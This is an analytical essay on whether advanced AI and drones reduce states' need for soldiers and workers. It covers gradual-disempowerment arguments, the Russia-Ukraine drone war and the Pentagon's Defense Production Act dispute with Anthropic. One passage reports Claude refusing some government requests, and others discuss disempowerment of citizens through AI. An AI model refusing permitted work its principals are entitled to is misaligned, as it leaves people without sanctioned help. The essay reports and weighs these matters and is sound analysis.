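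Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a more extreme version. In the past the rich needed workers, and states needed a large population to be productive and militarily strong. With human-level AI and capable robots, they would need neither. Elites could then reverse reforms such as public education, and would have no reason to support a basic income for people who lost their jobs. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, a very bad but possibly unlikely outcome, and thinks competition policy and political reform could help prevent it.

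*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that people influence the state both by voting and because it depends on their taxes, their work and their willingness to carry out orders. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. If machines also did the work of soldiers and police, the government would not have to worry about people refusing orders to fire on a crowd. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, if governments and companies replaced people one task at a time, each fearing that a rival would otherwise get ahead.

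Advanced AI would differ from missiles because it would replace workers as well as soldiers. When states ended conscription, they no longer needed millions of people as soldiers, but still needed them as workers and taxpayers. These people kept the vote, and social spending continued to grow in most rich countries. Top tax rates did fall, as Scheve and Stasavage's theory would predict. Scheve told Stanford News (2016) that drones and professional soldiers made a return to the high rates of the postwar years unlikely. So there is some evidence about what happens when a state needs fewer soldiers, but almost none about a modern state that needs neither soldiers nor workers. Oil states are perhaps the nearest example. Several tax their citizens very little and give them little political power, though they spend heavily to keep them content.

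### Would conquest pay?

The same change could make conquest more attractive. Today most of a rich country's income comes from its people's work. An invader can seize the mines and factories but will find it hard to make a hostile population work well. The fighting also destroys much of what the invader wanted, so countries usually gain more from trade than from conquest.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country produces 100 units of income a year, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to the owners of land, minerals and machines. An invader who drives the population into resistance might get some of the 40 and very little of the 60. If AI and robots do nearly all the work, perhaps 95 of the 100 go to the owners. The invader could then take the land and minerals, run its own AI systems there, and lose almost nothing when the people refuse to cooperate. The same reasoning applies whenever most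 income comes from things that can be stolen.

There are good reasons to doubt that wars of conquest would follow. Data centres and robot factories are easy to sabotage, and a defender who expected to lose could destroy them. The winner would still gain land and minerals, but would have to rebuild what was destroyed. The defender could also have an army of machines, and nuclear weapons would still deter attacks on countries that have them. Other states also have reason to resist conquest, as they did when Iraq seized Kuwait and its oil in 1990. The argument is most worrying for a small country with valuable resources, no strong allies and much less advanced AI than its neighbours.

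Fear of conquest is also one reason why the military burden might rise even as the participation ratio fell.

### Voters and owners

People could keep a good deal of power without being useful in war. Pensioners cannot fight and mostly do not work, yet democracies treat them generously because they vote. Many people also own houses or shares, directly or through a pension fund, and would receive part of the income that AI produces, while governments could tax the rest.

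Public consent would also still make a country easier to govern. Even a heavily automated state would have human judges, officials and officers for a long time, and many of them would refuse to serve a government they thought illegitimate. Officials whose jobs depended on elections would also have a personal interest in keeping elections.

But these protections depend on one another. Voters can tax AI companies only if the government obeys the election result, and shares are worth something only while courts enforce property rights. The example of pensioners is reassuring because they live among workers and soldiers whom the state still needs and who expect to become pensioners themselves. Votes and property would probably protect people for some time after their labour lost its value, and would protect them better if people used them early to spread ownership and prevent a small group from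 controlling automated forces.

### The return of conscription

Meanwhile, some governments have started seeking more soldiers. Croatia's parliament voted in October 2025 to bring back compulsory training, which the country had suspended in 2008. The training lasts two months, and the first recruits began in early 2026. Denmark extended conscription to women in July 2025 and decided to lengthen service from four months to eleven.

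Germany suspended conscription in 2011. In December 2025 the Bundestag passed a law that requires 18-year-old men to answer a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve, and gradually introduces compulsory medical examinations. Service remains voluntary, with pay of about €2,600 a month, and the Bundestag would have to vote again to make it compulsory. In November 2025 President Macron announced a voluntary ten-month service in France, starting with 3,000 people in 2026. In the United States, a defence law signed in December 2025 replaced self-registration for the draft with automatic registration of young men, to take effect within a year, but did not bring back the draft itself.

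These changes are evidence against any simple prediction that better weapons steadily reduce the demand for people. Governments close to Russia in particular seem to think that a long land war would use up soldiers faster than volunteers could replace them. But the planned forces are still small by past standards. Germany wants about 260,000 active soldiers by 2035, or 0.3 per cent of its population, and 200,000 reservists, who would bring the share to about 0.55 per cent. West Germany had nearly half a million soldiers in the 1980s, around 0.8 per cent of its population. Reaching Londoño Vélez's threshold of 2 per cent would take 1.7 million Germans in uniform.

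Registration and short training courses mainly make it easier to call up far more people later. They cost little compared with a standing mass army. A government might want them even if it expected drones to do most of the fighting, in case it was wrong. They are also a response to the AI and weapons of the mid-2020s, which still need many people to operate, supply and repair them.

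## Russia and Ukraine since 2022: drones, AI and the demand for people

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 with an army built around tanks and artillery. Within four years both sides relied on small, cheap drones for much of their scouting and killing, and software had begun to do some of the steering. Of recent wars between states, this one is the best test of whether machines reduce the demand for soldiers, although most of the drones still need a human pilot.

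Fighting continued in early December 2026. Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine, including Crimea, according to LBC's *Could the war in Ukraine be over in 2027?*. It had captured about 5,300 square kilometres in 2025 but made almost no net gain in 2026, according to Ynet's *החזית קפואה, המלחמה בוערת*. Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026) describes a new, so far unsuccessful Russian attempt to break through near Dobropillia, a small town in the eastern Donbas region.

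American, European and Ukrainian officials announced on 4 December that they were ready for peace talks with Russia, according to Fenbert (2026) in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*. They had no date for the talks. Dixon and Beznosiuk (2026) report in *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027* that at a meeting in Abu Dhabi in November the two sides had agreed in principle to exchange prisoners, but the Russian negotiators claimed to have no mandate even to discuss ending strikes on Ukraine's power grid.

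### Money and soldiers

Ukraine devotes almost as large a share of its economy to the war as the United States did in 1944, but a much smaller share of its population is in uniform. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks military spending, estimates that Ukraine spent 40 per cent of its GDP on the military in 2025. The American share peaked at 45 per cent during the Second World War, the British at 55 and the Soviet at 61. Russia spent 7.5 per cent, less than half the Soviet share in 1940, the year before Germany attacked.

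| | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending, 2025 | $84.1 billion | $190 billion |
| Share of GDP | 40% | 7.5% |
| Share of government spending | 63% | 20% |
| Armed forces, autumn 2026 | about 1 million | 1.55 million (authorised) |
| Share of population | about 2.6% | about 1.1% |
| Main source of new soldiers | Conscription | Paid volunteers |

The shares of government spending are SIPRI's, as reported in Censor.NET's *Ukraine’s defense spending rose by 20% to $84 billion*. The number of Ukrainian troops is an official figure from *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The number for Russia comes from *Putin signs latest decree increasing Russian military staff* (Farrell, 2026). It is the number of service members that a September decree allows, and Russia may have fewer. The population shares assume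 39 million people in Ukraine and 146 million in Russia.

Britain had about 11 per cent of its population in the armed forces at its peak, roughly four times Ukraine's share. That figure for Ukraine is probably too low, because the population total of 39 million seems to include people under Russian occupation. If the government could draw on only 30 million people, the share would be 3.3 per cent. The army is also a much larger share of the group it mostly recruits from. Ukraine has about 6.8 million men aged 25 to 59, and if nearly all its male soldiers were in that age group, roughly one in seven of those men would be in uniform.

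Ukraine could not sustain this burden alone. It received $52.2 billion of outside budget support in 2025, equal to about a quarter of its GDP. If it had all paid for the war, Ukraine would have financed only about 15 per cent of GDP itself. This is a lower bound, because much of the money paid for pensions, schools and other civilian spending. SIPRI does not count donated weapons as Ukrainian spending, so the war used up resources worth more than 40 per cent of GDP. The gap between what Ukraine financed and what the war used up is much larger than the gap between Harrison's two ways of counting American aid to Britain.

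Ukraine's military spending is also a larger share of GDP because its economy shrank by almost 30 per cent in 2022 and had only partly recovered by 2025. If the economy had been a quarter larger, the same spending would have been 32 per cent of GDP. SIPRI's *Trends in world military expenditure, 2025* (2026) uses International Monetary Fund estimates of GDP to calculate these shares, and Russia keeps much of its military budget secret. But no plausible correction would close the gap between the two countries. Even if Russia spends a record 17.1 trillion roubles (about $203 billion) on its military in 2027, as planned, its share would still be far below Ukraine's.

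### How each side finds soldiers

Russia has ordered one large call-up. In September 2022, after Ukraine broke through its lines near Kharkiv, it mobilised about 300,000 men, and hundreds of thousands of others left the country. Since then it has recruited mainly with money. Kyiv Independent's *Russia doubles down, setting stage for new phase of total war* reports that high salaries and signing bonuses bring in around 30,000 men a month, mostly from poor areas. UA.News' *W Rosji planuje się umorzyć długi rekrutom, którzy podpiszą kontrakt* cites nearly the same number from a German research institute and describes a bill that would write off debts of up to 10 million roubles (about $118,000) for men who sign up for at least a year.

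Some of these volunteers may not have had much choice. A Russian rights group received 15 reports in November 2026 of police detaining men, often for minor offences such as being drunk in public, and pressuring them to sign army contracts. UA.News claims in a headline that the practice covers almost the whole country (*У Росії гібридна мобілізація охопила майже всю країну*). Fifteen reports from several regions are too few to establish that, but they are reason enough to doubt that Russia's army is entirely voluntary.

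Russia's 30,000 recruits a month may no longer be enough to replace its losses. Ukraine's General Staff claims to have killed or seriously wounded 381,000 Russians from January to October 2026, or 38,000 a month, including 54,000 in October. ERR's *Ukraina, USA, EL ja NATO teatasid valmisolekust alustada Venemaaga rahuläbirääkimisi* cites a Bloomberg report that puts the November figure at nearly 70,000, based on an unnamed Western government's estimate. Ukraine has an interest in high numbers, and outsiders cannot check them. Rob Lee, an American military analyst, told the Kyiv Independent in the summer that Russian losses were roughly equal to recruitment, which had prevented Russia from forming new units. Even by his more cautious estimate, Russia was recruiting about a third of a million men a year just to keep its army the same size.

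On 1 September Vladimir Putin called rumours of another call-up "complete nonsense", according to Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense.’* (2026). Kyiv expected him to mobilise about 300,000 men in 2026 and the same number in 2027. Meduza saw no urgent military need for a call-up at the time, but found that Russia had spent four years passing laws that would make a new one harder to avoid.

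Ukraine has conscripted men since the start of the war. It can call up those aged 25 to 60, and the law sets no date for their release. In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that about 2 million men were evading service, which would be twice the number of soldiers, and that about 200,000 soldiers had deserted or left their units without permission.

In June Fedorov introduced contracts lasting from six to 24 months, with better pay for the infantry. Some months later Ukraine's military ombudsman proposed a points system for discharging long-serving soldiers. They would need 12 points, earning one for each month of combat missions and 0.2 for each month outside the combat zone, so they would qualify after a year of combat missions or five years outside the combat zone. Drones had not made these soldiers easy to replace, and Kyiv Independent's *Military Ombudsman's Office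 proposes points-based system for gradual discharge of service members* quotes the ombudsman, Olha Reshetylova, as saying that releasing many of the most experienced would be "a devastating blow".

### Civilian workers and data centres

Ukraine lets companies exempt workers it considers essential, and the Kyiv Independent describes the system as bloated and often corrupt. In November 2026 the government was preparing to let a company protect all its remaining staff if it regularly sent a certain proportion of its workforce to serve. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Koretsky*, the prime minister wanted this along with tougher penalties for evasion. Employers would choose whom to send. They know better than officials whom they can spare, but they also have a reason to give up their worst workers, who may not make good soldiers.

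Ukraine is well short of the limit Britain reached in 1943, when about a quarter of the workforce was in uniform. A million soldiers would be a quarter of a workforce of 4 million, and Ukraine has more than 4 million men of working age. Foreign factories also make many of its weapons. By December 2026 the European Union had provided €19.9 billion for defence under its latest loan, and Fraza's *Weekly Digest of Events in Ukraine (November 29* (2026) reports that about two thirds of the newest instalment would go to products from European companies. The tightest limit on Ukraine's mobilisation seems to be how many people are willing to serve or can be forced to by the state.

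Russia has a larger population than Ukraine, but by 2025 its unemployment rate had fallen to just over 2 per cent, so the army and the factories were competing for workers. According to Главком's *Росія розширює обов’язки строковиків*, a law of November 2026 lets conscripts serve in fire brigades, which its sponsors said would help relieve staff shortages. In one district of the Kirov region, companies must agree to carry out mobilisation tasks or risk losing their employees' exemptions.

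The Russian state has also started to claim computing power. A decree of November 2026 orders an inventory of spare capacity in private data centres, and a government commission will be able to demand that capacity at 24 hours' notice. Deschide.md's *Ordinul dat de Putin după ce dronele ucrainene au început să lovească* reports that in October Ukrainian drones attacked data centres belonging to Yandex and Sberbank, Russia's two leading AI developers. The three Yandex sites housed all of the company's working supercomputers. Neither company would say whether the machines were damaged. The decree gives the state control over a resource that hardly mattered in earlier mobilisations, but so far that control exists only on paper, and Russia has few advanced chips.

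### From hobby shops to millions of drones

Ukraine had a few hundred drones at the start of the war and was making millions a year by September 2025, according to *Introduction* (2025), an essay by the military historian Eliot Cohen for CSIS, a Washington think tank. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that pilots fly into targets using goggles that show the view from the drone's camera.

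Yearly drone figures come mostly from governments. Ukraine's defence ministry reported buying about 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025. Putin claimed that Russia made more than 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024. Planned purchases may differ from output, and these totals count a $500 FPV drone the same as a long-range attack drone that costs a hundred times as much. They still show that production grew very quickly without anything like Willow Run.

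Ukraine could do this because FPV drones are easy to assemble. Volunteers learned to build them at home from mail-order parts. In 2022 soldiers and charities bought hobbyist camera drones, and engineers began fitting them with explosives. That summer the government started a fundraising campaign, the Army of Drones, and in 2023 it set up an agency, Brave1, to test and finance new designs. Hundreds of companies entered the business, many of them founded after the invasion.

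Russia gives large state-backed factories a bigger role. The best known, at Alabuga in Tatarstan, makes long-range attack drones from an Iranian design. Russian volunteers and small firms also supply FPV drones.

Both countries depend heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics for their drones. Re: Russia, an analysis site, cites an American estimate that China supplies about 90 per cent of Russia's imported microelectronics. Drone output grew rapidly partly because both sides could buy from China's civilian electronics industry, which neither had to mobilise. A country at war with China could not do this as easily.

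Shells were much harder to produce. In 2022, according to CSIS, the United States made only slightly more 155 mm artillery rounds in a month than Ukraine fired in a day. Russia could not meet its own needs either, and turned to North Korea and Iran.

### What the AI does

Most of the technical progress in this war has come from cheap cameras, batteries and radio links. AI's role is growing, but people still make most of the important decisions.

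| Function | What the software does | How far in use |
|---|---|---|
| Data fusion | Puts drone video, satellite images and reports on a shared map | Routine in the Ukrainian forces |
| Target recognition | Marks likely vehicles or soldiers in video | Regular use, usually with a person confirming |
| Terminal guidance | Flies the last stretch to a target the pilot has chosen | Used in combat, but on a small share of drones in 2025 |
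| Ground robots | Carry supplies, collect the wounded, lay mines, sometimes shoot | Regular for transport, mostly by remote control |
| Independent choice of targets | Searches an area and picks what to attack | Trials and claims that outsiders cannot verify |

Ukrainian forces share a map through a system called Delta, which a volunteer group started. It saves officers from piecing together reports by telephone. Much of Delta is ordinary software, but AI helps by searching video. In 2024 the defence ministry said its recognition software was spotting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. The ministry did not publish an error rate, so it is unclear how many of these were real and worth attacking.

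Terminal guidance lets an FPV drone keep steering towards its target after losing its radio link to the pilot. Hills, trees or jamming can cut the link as the drone descends, so the pilot marks the target while the picture is still clear. The software then steers towards the target by keeping it in the centre of the camera image. In July 2025 Auterion, a drone software company, announced an American contract to send Ukraine 33,000 kits that could do this. That would equip less than 1 per cent of the FPV drones Ukraine planned to buy that year, although other firms also supplied guidance modules. Both armies also avoid jamming without AI by connecting drones to their pilots with long fibre-optic cables.

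Claims about full autonomy need more caution. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself. It is not clear how often the drone did this, or how often it chose the right targets.

Ground robots have spread more slowly than drones because mud, craters and rubble stop them. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported an attack near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones, which dozens of people controlled remotely. The attack demonstrated what was possible, but Ukraine did not normally attack this way. Nine months later, CSIS wrote that ground systems had "begun to appear". When Fedorov announced an "Army of Robots" initiative in September 2026, after leaving office, he illustrated it with an AI-generated video of hypothetical machines.

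### Fewer soldiers, or different ones?

Cohen asks whether unmanned weapons make a small population less of a disadvantage, and at sea they clearly have. Ukraine had almost no large warships, yet its unmanned boats and other systems helped to inflict losses of more than 30 per cent on Russia's Black Sea Fleet and kept the rest from operating freely. Unmanned weapons have had a similar effect on long-range bombing. Ynet reports that Ukraine hit a Russian refinery every three days on average in the first eight months of 2026, and later struck one about 2,700 kilometres from its border. In the Second World War, a campaign like this needed thousands of bombers and very large numbers of aircrew, many of whom died.

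On land, it is less clear whether drones reduce the need for soldiers. Drones can watch a strip of ground several kilometres deep and attack almost anyone who crosses it, so a few soldiers can hold a position that once needed many more. This probably explains why Russia gained so little ground in 2026 despite its larger army. But Ukraine still has too few infantry. Some units are at half strength, according to ABC News, and commanders do not have enough troops to fully exploit what the drones achieve. A deputy battalion commander near Pokrovsk said his unit could barely hold its existing sector. Nick Reynolds, of a British defence institute, says tired soldiers with nobody to relieve them are more likely to become casualties.

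Drones may still save labour despite the shortage, because the supply of willing soldiers could have fallen faster than the need for them. Nobody can observe how many men Ukraine would have needed without drones. Ukraine has also managed some attacks with the infantry it has. One commander claimed that a ten-month operation had retaken 875 square kilometres, but at that pace recovering all the land Russia holds would take more than a century.

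Pay is a better guide to which people are scarce. Ukraine's new contracts offer extra money for infantry service, which suggests that infantrymen are harder to find than drone pilots, partly because infantry work is so dangerous. Even with drones, the army still needs infantrymen to occupy trenches, clear buildings and hold the ground afterwards, and they are its hardest people to replace.

Drones have also created new jobs, because people have to fly them, repair them, change their radio frequencies when the enemy jams them, and supply them with batteries and explosives. Neither army publishes a count of these people, so it is impossible to say how many replaced infantrymen and how many were additional. Only a small fraction of Ukraine's million soldiers serve at the front, but this is not necessarily because of drones, since armies had large support services long before them.

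The new drone jobs may widen the pool of recruits a little. A pilot does not have to carry a heavy pack or storm a trench, so people who would make poor infantry can do the job. *Can women solve Ukraine's manpower problem?* (Hodunova, 2026) shows an all-women drone crew in a special unit of the National Guard. More than 70,000 women were serving in the Ukrainian army in January 2025, all of them volunteers. However, drone factories would also want to keep good drone technicians.

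One side's drones can increase the other side's need for soldiers. If Ukraine's figures are roughly right, Russia has to replace tens of thousands of soldiers every month, and drones cause a large part of those losses. Russian drones have the same effect on Ukraine on a smaller scale, and they make it dangerous to bring fresh troops forward. So a weapon that lets one army hold a trench with fewer people can still increase the total number of soldiers the two countries lose and have to replace.

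Overall, drones have probably reduced the number of soldiers needed to defend each kilometre of front, but they have not removed the need for a large army in a long war. The drones used so far have mostly been remotely controlled, and better AI could reduce the need for people. If one pilot could supervise ten drones, fewer pilots would be needed, and capable ground robots could take over some of the work of carrying supplies and standing guard.

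### Is it a total war?

Mara Karlin, a former American defence official, argued in *The Return of Total War* (Foreign Affairs, 2024) that wars like the one in Ukraine mark the end of an era of limited conflicts. As Re: Russia summarises her definition, countries in a total war mobilise all their resources and people, put the war before every other aim of the state, attack a wide range of targets and reorganise their economies around it. The war in Ukraine has required huge numbers of men, tanks and shells as well as drones. Military experts were right about the drones, but they had expected future wars to be short and dominated by advanced technology.

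By that definition the war is much more total for Ukraine than for Russia. Ukraine spends 63 per cent of its budget on the military, which shows that it has put the war first. Russia has had civilian budgets to protect. It has also tried hard to avoid a second call-up, which the Kyiv Independent treats as perhaps the main argument against calling the war total. Even Ukraine has not tried to mobilise all its people, since it allows men aged 18 to 24 to leave the country.

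The Kyiv Independent finds a stronger case for calling the war total in the attacks far behind the front. In the summer of 2026 Ukraine struck refineries, ports and the warehouses of Wildberries, a Russian online retailer. Russia attacked warehouses belonging to Ukrainian supermarkets and parcel companies, as well as cargo ships and port facilities around Odesa. The Ukrainian analyst Mykola Bielieskov calls this "a textbook total war proportional to new technologies". He qualifies the term with good reason, because the reach of their missiles and drones has limited both sides. Russia's choice of targets fits the description of total war much better than its recruitment does.

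In *Ukraine and the New Way of War*, Lissner and Warden (2026) draw the opposite lesson, that a long and very destructive war can remain limited. Russia has threatened to use nuclear weapons but has not used them, and the United States has sent weapons and intelligence but no troops. Each side kept testing what the other would tolerate. Lissner and Warden think this restraint may prolong a war, because neither side dares to do what might end it quickly. Their argument is compatible with Karlin's, since they are mainly describing limits on the great powers. For Ukraine, whose survival as a state is at stake, those limits mean staying highly mobilised for longer.

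The Russian scholars Kashin and Sushentsov (2024) go further than Karlin about what armies will need. In *Warfare in a New Epoch*, they argue that volunteers alone cannot fully fight a war like this, and that mass mobilisation "becomes inevitable". They also think GDP is a poor guide to military strength, because services make up about 78 per cent of the American economy and 73 per cent of the European Union's, and most are of little use for making weapons. They point out that the G7 countries produce 44 per cent of world output and Russia 3.2 per cent, but that Ukraine's supporters could not match Russia's supply of shells.

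Both authors work at Russian state universities, and the article repeats the government's account of why the war began. Their point about industry is still sound, because Cohen's figures for American shell production support it. Their point about volunteers looked weaker in the two years after they wrote, when Russia kept attacking with men it had mostly paid to join, but it looks stronger now that paid recruits can barely replace the losses. If Putin orders another large call-up, that will be good evidence for their view, at least for wars fought with the drones of the mid-2020s.

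Kashin and Sushentsov also expect big armies to revive governments' interest in schools and health care, and claim this is already starting in Russia. But Russia has mostly offered its recruits salaries, bonuses and debt relief, which don't give them more say in how the country is governed.

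## Laws that could compel AI companies in wartime

Few laws give the state as direct a claim on computing power as Russia's decree on data centres. The United States and China have most of the world's leading AI companies, and both would have to rely on older and broader laws. The main American one is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It then punished the company under different laws, so no court has decided what the government can compel an AI company to do under the DPA.

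### The Defense Production Act, title by title

The original Defense Production Act had seven titles. Congress let four lapse in 1953, including Title II, which had allowed the president to requisition property (take it for the state's use and pay compensation). Titles I, III and VII remain in force.

Title I lets the president require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before its other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities. The Pentagon puts priority ratings on roughly 300,000 orders a year, mostly for ordinary military goods from companies that want the business. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison, and the government can ask a court to order compliance. For a large AI company, the court order would matter far more than the fine. In return for complying, a company is protected from damages claims by customers whose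 orders it delays to fill a rated one.

In a hypothetical case, a cloud company has 100,000 AI chips, and its customers have booked 90,000 of them. If the army placed a rated order for 30,000, the company might give it the 10,000 idle chips and take the other 20,000 from its civilian customers, who would lose more than a fifth of what they had booked.

Title III lets the president buy goods, promise to buy them or pay for new capacity. In October 2026 the government prepared to support oil production and refining in this way, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that DPA money also went to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York that month. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute,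 Grabow complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. If a gas pipeline qualifies for this money, a data centre or the power station beside it probably would too.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from companies. President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order to make AI companies report on their largest training runs, the results of safety tests and who held their model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. The reporting rules did not require companies to build, sell or change anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

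The same title allows companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence with some protection from antitrust law. Trump invoked this power in June 2026 to get arms manufacturers to work together on munitions shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Rival AI companies could perhaps use a similar agreement to share chips in a war.

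### A short renewal

The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress renewed it for ten weeks, until 11 December. The clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), changed the expiry date but not the act's powers. Trump signed the spending bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) confirms that the bill extended the government's defence production powers.

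A longer renewal has been stuck in Congress. The House voted in July to extend the act through 2031 as part of its annual defence bill, as Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA* reports. The bill passed by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on their chamber's version, partly over the war with Iran. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives the Senate vote as 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections.

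If the law lapsed, the government would lose its powers to place priority orders and demand information, but the sections on voluntary agreements and protection from lawsuits are permanent. In a major war, Congress would presumably restore the lost powers within days. The short renewal matters more in a peacetime dispute, where a company could try to hold out until the deadline.

### The Pentagon's demand

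Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks. Its terms, which the Pentagon had accepted, prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. But in January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

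On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until Friday 27 February to agree. Hegseth said the government might use the DPA to obtain Claude on its own terms if Amodei refused. Amodei refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would treat the company as a risk to the military's supply chain.

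The formal decision followed on 3 March. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Hegseth found that Claude posed a significant risk, that removing it was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and barred contractors from using them in work for the military.

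The Pentagon argues that Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and that a software supplier should not add its own rules. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when they need it. If a company can block a mission because it disagrees with the military about what a contract allows, that is a problem for military planners, even if the company is usually right.

Anthropic argued that AI models were not yet reliable enough to choose targets without a person, and that AI makes it possible to combine scattered, legally available data about people into something close to mass surveillance. It also pointed out that the Pentagon had signed a contract with limits on both uses, and argued that a buyer who no longer likes a contract can normally end it and go elsewhere. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, so the military had an alternative.

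Threatening to commandeer Claude and then banning it as dangerous was not strictly contradictory, because a supplier can be both hard to replace and unreliable. But the ban suggests that the Pentagon could manage without Claude, which would have made it harder to argue that it needed compulsory powers to obtain the model.

### Dropping the limits or retraining the model

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the legality of the DPA threat depends on what the government was demanding. In an analysis that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* excerpts, he distinguishes two possible demands. The government might want the existing Claude model without the limits in Anthropic's contract, or it might want Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refuses. He thinks the first demand was more likely.

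An order for Claude without the contract limits is fairly similar to an order for steel. A mill that rolls plate for cargo ships can roll the same plate for destroyers, and has no say in where the destroyers go. The government would argue that Claude, like the plate, is the same product whatever it is used for. Anthropic would answer that it has never sold Claude to anyone without these limits, so the government is asking for a different product.

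Under the DPA's Title I regulations, a supplier generally has to accept a rated order, but it may refuse if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or wants something it does not supply. The drafters had in mind terms such as price and payment, and it is unclear whether an AI company's ban on using its models for surveillance would also count. The closest precedent favours the government. During California's energy crisis in January 2001, the Clinton administration used the DPA to make gas companies keep supplying a utility that they feared could not pay. The companies had to deliver their normal product on terms they would otherwise have refused.

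The law is much harder to apply to retraining. Anthropic would have to design a new model, which takes researchers' judgement as well as computing power. In 2020 the government used Title I to order ventilators from General Motors, which did not normally make them. But GM was already preparing to build them with a specialist manufacturer, so the case is weak evidence that the government could compel a company that objects.

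It is much harder for an inspector to check whether engineers have properly removed a model's refusals, and what else they changed, than to weigh a steel plate and test its strength. Engineers who disagreed with an order to remove refusals could do the work slowly or badly without anyone being able to prove it. Anthropic could also argue that the values it trains into Claude are a form of expression, and that the First Amendment protects it from having to change them. No court has ruled on that argument, and it might be weaker in a war.

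In practice the two demands may be hard to separate. Some of Claude's restrictions are in the contract and others come from its training, so the army could win the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and still find that it refuses some tasks. The army would then have to ask for Claude to be retrained, or for the weights so that its own engineers could retrain it.

Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to ask AI companies about their models, which, as Rozenshtein points out, makes it harder for Anthropic to claim that the act does not cover AI at all. But the authority to ask a company about its model is much narrower than the authority to tell it how to build one. Rozenshtein would prefer Congress to set rules for autonomous weapons and surveillance, which would leave the government and AI companies with less to dispute. That seems right for peacetime, but in a war for survival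 Congress would probably write permissive rules. A company that objected would then be defying a recent law rather than a doubtful reading of an old one.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the supply-chain decision in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. It won in California and lost in Washington.

The law at issue in the California case refers to "an adversary" who might sabotage or subvert military systems. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that a company enforcing its contract in good faith does not fit that description. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her conclusion that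 officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company.

The Washington case concerned a 2018 procurement law that covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court ruled two to one that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic probably meant well, but wrote that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The court also saw no retaliation, noting that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy about AI safety and had acted only when the contract talks failed.

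Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously", and thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading seems more natural because almost every supplier decides what its product will and will not do. The National Law Review warns that under the majority's reading, the government could blacklist a software company because it can push updates or cut off customers who do not pay.

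The evidence for the Pentagon's fears was mixed. The worry about reliability had a basis because Claude had refused some government requests, although Anthropic later fixed those problems. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version of Claude after installation. The majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

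On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The ruling stands in the meantime, but it covers only work for the military and does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

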